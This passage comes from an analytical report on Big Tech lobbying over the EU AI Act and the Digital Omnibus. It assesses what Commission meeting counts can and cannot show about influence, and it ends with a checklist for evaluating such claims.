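The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels. That claim is hard to reconcile with workshops restricted to one kind of participant, although civil society got its own workshop after the third draft.

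The papers showed that Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the mandatory risks to the optional ones. The third draft made that change. The Observatory concluded that the companies had coordinated. They may also have copied the wording from a trade association. Eight current and former MEPs wrote to Virkkunen to express "great concern" about how the draft treated such risks.

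The groups called on the Commission to stand firm against the tech industry. They also questioned the Commission's choice of three contractors with ties to model developers. The Commission did not answer their questions before publication, and neither did two of the contractors. The third, Wavestone, would not say what it did for the AI Office.

Meeting counts came up again in October 2025, during a debate about pausing parts of the Act. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, quotes the two groups as saying that Big Tech averaged more than one meeting a day with Commission officials. If this is based on their count of 146 meetings in the first half of 2025, it is true only of working days, which made up about 125 of the 181 days. Vranken urged the Commission to enforce its digital laws more firmly.

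### The Digital Omnibus, 2026

The following month the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would delay part of the AI Act by almost a year and a half. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposals with what companies and trade associations had asked for. Many of the lobby papers came from the Commission's public consultation, so the groups did not have to wait for document requests to get them.

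Three of the comparisons concern the AI Act:

- **Delay.** Meta wanted to pause the Act. The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted to postpone all or part of it until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance or standards were ready.
- **Registration.** Companies can decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk area poses no significant risk, but must then enter it in a public database. The Commission proposed dropping that duty, as DOT Europe had requested. DigitalEurope had wanted to abolish mandatory registration altogether.
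- **Sensitive data.** The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use data on matters such as ethnicity or health to detect bias. Google asked to extend this to all AI systems, and the Commission proposed a wider exception.

The comparison covers eight changes. In *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), The Good Lobby, another campaign group, counts seven that closely match Big Tech's positions. The eighth is presumably the loosening of limits on automated decisions, which the Observatory and LobbyControl attribute mainly to insurers. A match does not show who persuaded the Commission. For example, the German government had lobbied for the same thing as Google on one of the data protection changes.

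The groups also counted meetings with MEPs and reported that Meta had met far-right MEPs 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous term. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because most MEPs did not have to report their meetings for much of the previous term. The groups called on the Parliament to reject the Omnibus.

This time the Business and Human Rights Centre invited three companies and five trade associations to respond, according to its *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. Google and Microsoft did not reply (*Google did not respond*; *Microsoft did not respond*). DigitalEurope (2026) did, objecting that the Observatory repeatedly described it as representing only or mainly Big Tech. The Observatory and LobbyControl had written that all the Big Tech companies were members of DigitalEurope, but they had also put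 its demands under the heading "Big Tech's lobby position".

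## What meeting counts can and cannot show about influence

The Observatory and LobbyControl use their meeting counts to argue that lobbying weakened the AI Act. The argument has four steps:

1. Companies and trade associations had most of the Commission's meetings on AI.
2. They asked for lighter rules on general-purpose AI.
3. The rules became lighter.
4. Therefore their access produced the result.

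The counts support only the first step, and even there, a 78% share for business means little unless the reader knows its usual share.

### How unusual the industry share was

Business dominates the Commission's meetings on most subjects. Katzemich and colleagues found that from 2019 to early 2024 the Commission met commercial interests three times as often as non-commercial ones. In 2023 it held 93 meetings on AI with industry and 21 with non-commercial interests, a ratio of about 4.4 to one. At the usual three to one, industry would have had 85 or 86 of those 114 meetings, about eight fewer than it did.

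Business had 78.31% of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's meetings, civil society had 17.47%, and others, mainly research institutes, had 4.22%. The shares for meetings on AI were nearly the same, at 77.5%, 17.5% and 5%.

Industry's share of the AI meetings looks more unusual against another baseline. Companies and business associations had 62% of all Commission meetings in von der Leyen's first term, according to an analysis by the German news service Table.Media, reported by Brussels Signal. At that rate, industry would have had 74 of the 120 meetings on AI, 19 fewer than it did.

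These comparisons are rough because each one sorts organisations differently. The three-to-one ratio uses the Register's self-declared categories and seems to leave out consultancies and law firms, which have their own category. For von der Leyen's meetings, LobbyControl sorted the organisations itself. The counts also depend on the database: LobbyControl's 2024 report lists 125 meetings for Google in one table and 135 in another. Businesses probably had a larger share of meetings on AI than of meetings on average, but the difference may be only 8 to 19 meetings, and some of it could come from how the organisations were sorted.

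The groups can fairly complain that the Commission's meetings were unbalanced, even if such an imbalance is normal. Von der Leyen's own working methods told commissioners to seek some balance in whom they met, and Katzemich and colleagues use the 78.31% to show that she did not. But the imbalance does not explain why industry would win on this particular law. In 2021 industry had 75% of the meetings on the EU's digital services and markets laws, yet LobbyControl lists the Digital Markets Act among civil society's successes.

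Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2025) uses the same kind of records but has a very different main finding, that NGOs gained access under von der Leyen. They had 2,747 meetings, about 200 more than under the previous president, Jean-Claude Juncker, while the total number of lobby contacts fell by 19%. NGOs' share rose from 15.9% to 22.2%, and that of companies and business associations fell from 67.5% to 62%.

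Both accounts can be true, because the NGOs Table.Media meant worked largely on climate policy, and civil society's share of the AI meetings, 17.5%, was below the NGOs' overall share. Like the Observatory, Table.Media assumes a link between meetings and influence when it treats more meetings as a chance to shape the climate laws.

By 2025 the NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' cabinets had fallen back to 16%, against 40% for companies and 29% for trade associations, according to The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026). Trindade Pereira's *Who has the Commission had meetings with* gives similar figures for the first four months of the new term, although they also cover meetings with managers.

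### What industry asked for

The lobby papers leave little doubt that Google and Microsoft wanted lighter rules for developers of general-purpose AI. But the 78% also includes companies with the opposite interest, such as small firms that build products on other companies' models.

Companies asking for lighter rules may well have dominated the 93 meetings, since Google had more than anyone else. But nobody seems to have sorted the meetings by what the lobbyists wanted, and many of the records don't have enough information to do so.

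### Whether the rules became lighter

Whether the rules became stricter depends on the starting point. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) compares the final draft with the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no specific duties for general-purpose AI. By that comparison, the rules became stricter. The groups start instead from the Parliament's position of June 2023, in which Article 28b set duties for every developer of a foundation model.

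The final Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, and extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add others.

| Duty in the Parliament's Article 28b | Final Act: all general-purpose models | Final Act: models with systemic risk |
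|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy | Dropped | Kept for systemic risks |
| Check training data for suitability and bias | Reduced to documentation | Nothing extra |
| Test performance, safety and cybersecurity, for example with independent experts | Dropped | Largely kept, but outside experts are optional |
| Reduce energy use | Reduced to documentation | Nothing extra |
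| Give technical information to companies that build on the model | Kept, except for open-source models | Kept for open-source models too |
| Run a quality management system | Dropped | Nothing extra |
| Register the model in an EU database | Dropped | Replaced by a duty to notify the Commission |
| Build in safeguards against illegal content (generative models) | Dropped | Nothing extra |
| Publish a summary of copyrighted training data (generative models) | Kept, and widened to all training content | Same |

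The negotiators also added requirements that every developer have a policy for complying with copyright law and that developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents.

In March 2024 the Observatory wrote that the deal had deleted most of the Parliament's binding obligations and left only transparency rules, except for models above the threshold. That is about right for models below the threshold, where five of the nine duties disappeared and two became paperwork. Above it, the most important duties survived in some form. They include checks on fundamental rights, which the Observatory gave as its example of a deleted duty, because the Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to those rights. The joint press release went too far in claiming that general-purpose AI was "largely exempted" from the rules.

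The Observatory played down the upper level by pointing out that only GPT-4 met the threshold at the time. Training runs have since grown much larger, and the leading models from all the big developers are now almost certainly above it.

The companies' own requests had mixed results. Google and Aleph Alpha failed to persuade the EU to regulate uses instead of models. Google also failed to stop the upper level of duties, and neither Google nor Microsoft could prevent the duty to publish information about training data. Microsoft did better on other points, since the Act does not require independent experts and applies the heaviest duties only to the most capable models, though Microsoft had wanted no duties for the rest. A rejected request does not prove that lobbying failed, because lobbyists may ask for more than they expect to get.

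The two levels of duties probably helped smaller developers more than Big Tech, whose best models fall under the heavier level. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable" for the company, and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was also satisfied.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The delay the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus was for high-risk systems and did not postpone these duties.

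The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). It is too early to know how strictly the Commission will use these powers, but France, Germany and Italy did not get the codes of conduct without any sanctions that they had wanted.

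### Who decided

The last step of the argument assumes that the officials in the count could change the result. The Commission took part in the trilogue, but the Parliament and the Council had to agree on the text, and the resistance to Article 28b came from three national governments. The Commission's list leaves out lobbying of those governments. Germany's ministries published nothing comparable, and Katzemich and colleagues note that the public may never learn what position Germany took in a Council negotiation.

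According to the Observatory itself, the decisive lobbying took place in Paris and Berlin. It wrote that Big Tech had drowned out other voices in Brussels, but that Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales".

Mistral had only 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who had access to President Emmanuel Macron. While in office in 2022, O had called for more regulation of AI. A year later, O helped launch the open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would harm Europe's competitiveness. O and Mensch also sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI, together with Meta and Google. According to the Observatory, France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues, and French senators criticised the apparent conflict of interest.

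Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Elysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the top of the state make an announcement based on it the next. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, though the words the Observatory quotes do not mention the AI Act. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Macron as openly lobbying for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral.

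Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economy Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing. Andrulis also met the whole government at its August retreat in Meseberg. The company's lobby papers argued for regulating only the uses of AI models, and the German government took up this argument.

That sequence fits the groups' argument, but the governments had their own reasons. In April 2023, before any of the 12 meetings, an internal memo at the German Economy Ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the media were covering it so widely. A government that wants a national AI champion will probably both meet the company often and oppose rules that might hold it back. In that case the meetings and the policy have a common cause, and the number of meetings is weak evidence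 of how much the company changed the policy.

Microsoft's role is less clear. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two were already negotiating while Mistral lobbied to soften the Act. Green MEPs asked commissioners Breton and Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The overlap is a good reason to ask, but it does not show that Mistral was acting for Microsoft, since Mistral would have gained from lighter rules even without Microsoft.

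If the Observatory is right about Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the Commission count misses the contacts that mattered most. The groups could reply that Big Tech lobbied through several channels and that its work in Brussels made later lobbying easier. This is plausible, but the evidence would have to come from documents and witnesses, as most of the Observatory's better evidence does.

### Whether access leads to success

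A large business share of meetings is clearly not enough to predict which way an institution will go. In 2023 business had 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI, most of them before the June vote, yet the Parliament then adopted the strictest rules of the three institutions. A few months earlier, the Observatory had written that the lobbying "generated the desired results", because the Parliament and the Council had both postponed the issue. Lobbying may have softened even the Parliament's text, since MEPs dropped their plan to treat all such systems as high-risk.

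In *The Anatomy of Engagement*, a thesis on Croatian lobbying over the AI Act, Noršić (2024) summarises two further difficulties from earlier research. First, officials seek out companies for technical knowledge, so a meeting may have been the official's idea. Second, lobbying the Commission tends to work best before it has made a proposal, and by 2023 the proposal was two years old. The second point is weaker here than usual, because the proposal had barely addressed general-purpose AI and the Commission still took part in the trilogue.

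*Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024) is the best direct test of access, though it covers EU regulations other than the AI Act. Logeart studied 482 regulations that the Commission could adopt without a vote in the Parliament or the Council. The Commission published a draft of each one, took comments for four weeks and adopted a final text. Logeart counted a comment as successful if it matched a change between the draft and the final version. She identified matches in two ways, by looking for shared wording and by using the language model GPT-4 to judge.

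Logeart then linked the commenters to the Commission's meetings list and compared similar comments from organisations with and without meetings. Comments from organisations with meetings had 22% to 29% higher odds of success. GPT-4 classified about 13% of organisations' comments as successful, and a 29% increase in odds would raise such a comment's chance of success only from 13% to about 16%.

The advantage of access was concentrated among organisations with nine or more meetings, while those with one to three did no better than those with none. Meetings with directors-general, or with the Commission's president and vice-presidents, were also associated with more success than meetings with cabinet members, but a simple count gives every meeting the same weight.

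The timing of the meetings matters most for the AI figures. Logeart used the change of Commission in December 2019 to separate old contacts from new ones. When the model included every type of contact, meetings held around the time of the comment made no detectable difference, but having met members of the previous Commission who were still there helped. Logeart concludes that political connections matter more than the information lobbyists bring, and calls these connections "the key driver of success through access" in the abstract of a revised version (Logeart, 2025).

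A count of one year's meetings on AI therefore measures a kind of contact that had no clear effect of its own in this study. The count may still identify companies with lasting connections, such as Google. O's ties to Macron are also the kind of connection to look for, given Logeart's results, but they were in Paris and the Commission's data does not cover them.

These results may not carry over to the AI Act, which had to pass through the Parliament and the Council. Logeart matched comments on features such as length, complexity and language, so better arguments could still explain part of the difference. Earlier studies also disagree about who wins. Logeart cites research that found business more successful and a 2015 study by Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall that found an advantage for citizen groups.

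Some organisations may not need access to influence policy. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) uses a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organisations were more likely to feel that they got what they wanted, even if they hardly lobbied. On Covid policy, business groups and economically important sectors also had an advantage. The survey measures perceptions and does not cover AI, but it suggests that governments may protect an industry they consider important without being asked. Limiting meetings would do little to correct such a bias towards business.

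To measure success on the AI Act itself, a researcher would need to compare each organisation's demands with the text before and after. Several studies go part of the way:

- **Preferences.** Tallberg and colleagues (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed responses to the Commission's public consultations. All types of organisation supported some regulation, but business wanted looser rules than the others, especially in countries with a strong AI industry. The study leaves open who influenced the final Act.
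- **Text analysis.** Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, used computer-assisted text analysis to look for the influence of interest groups through the consultation. The thesis predates the Parliament's position and the main dispute over foundation models.
- **Interviews.** Padeiro (2024), in *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, interviewed policymakers in the Council about the five big American companies. The thesis assumes from the start that lobbying had influence, so it is better suited to describing how the companies lobbied than to testing whether they succeeded.

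Logeart's method would be hard to apply to the trilogue, where the drafts and many of the demands were secret. The method should work better for the detailed rules that the Commission can later adopt on its own under the Act, since the Commission normally publishes drafts of those for comment.

### Checking an "X% of meetings" claim

- **Who counts as business?** Check whether the figure covers all companies and trade associations or only Big Tech, and where think tanks and consultancies went.
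- **Which meetings?** Look for the dates, the officials covered and the search terms. Do not compare totals from before and after January 2025.
- **How many?** Get the numbers behind the percentage and, if possible, the list of meetings.
- **What is normal?** Find the business share for other subjects in the same years, with organisations sorted the same way.
- **Who decided?** If the decision lay with MEPs or national governments, Commission meetings are indirect evidence at best.
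- **What changed?** Compare the lobbyists' demands with the text before and after, and note which earlier text the claim starts from.
- **What else could explain it?** Officials may have wanted the same thing already or arranged the meetings themselves.
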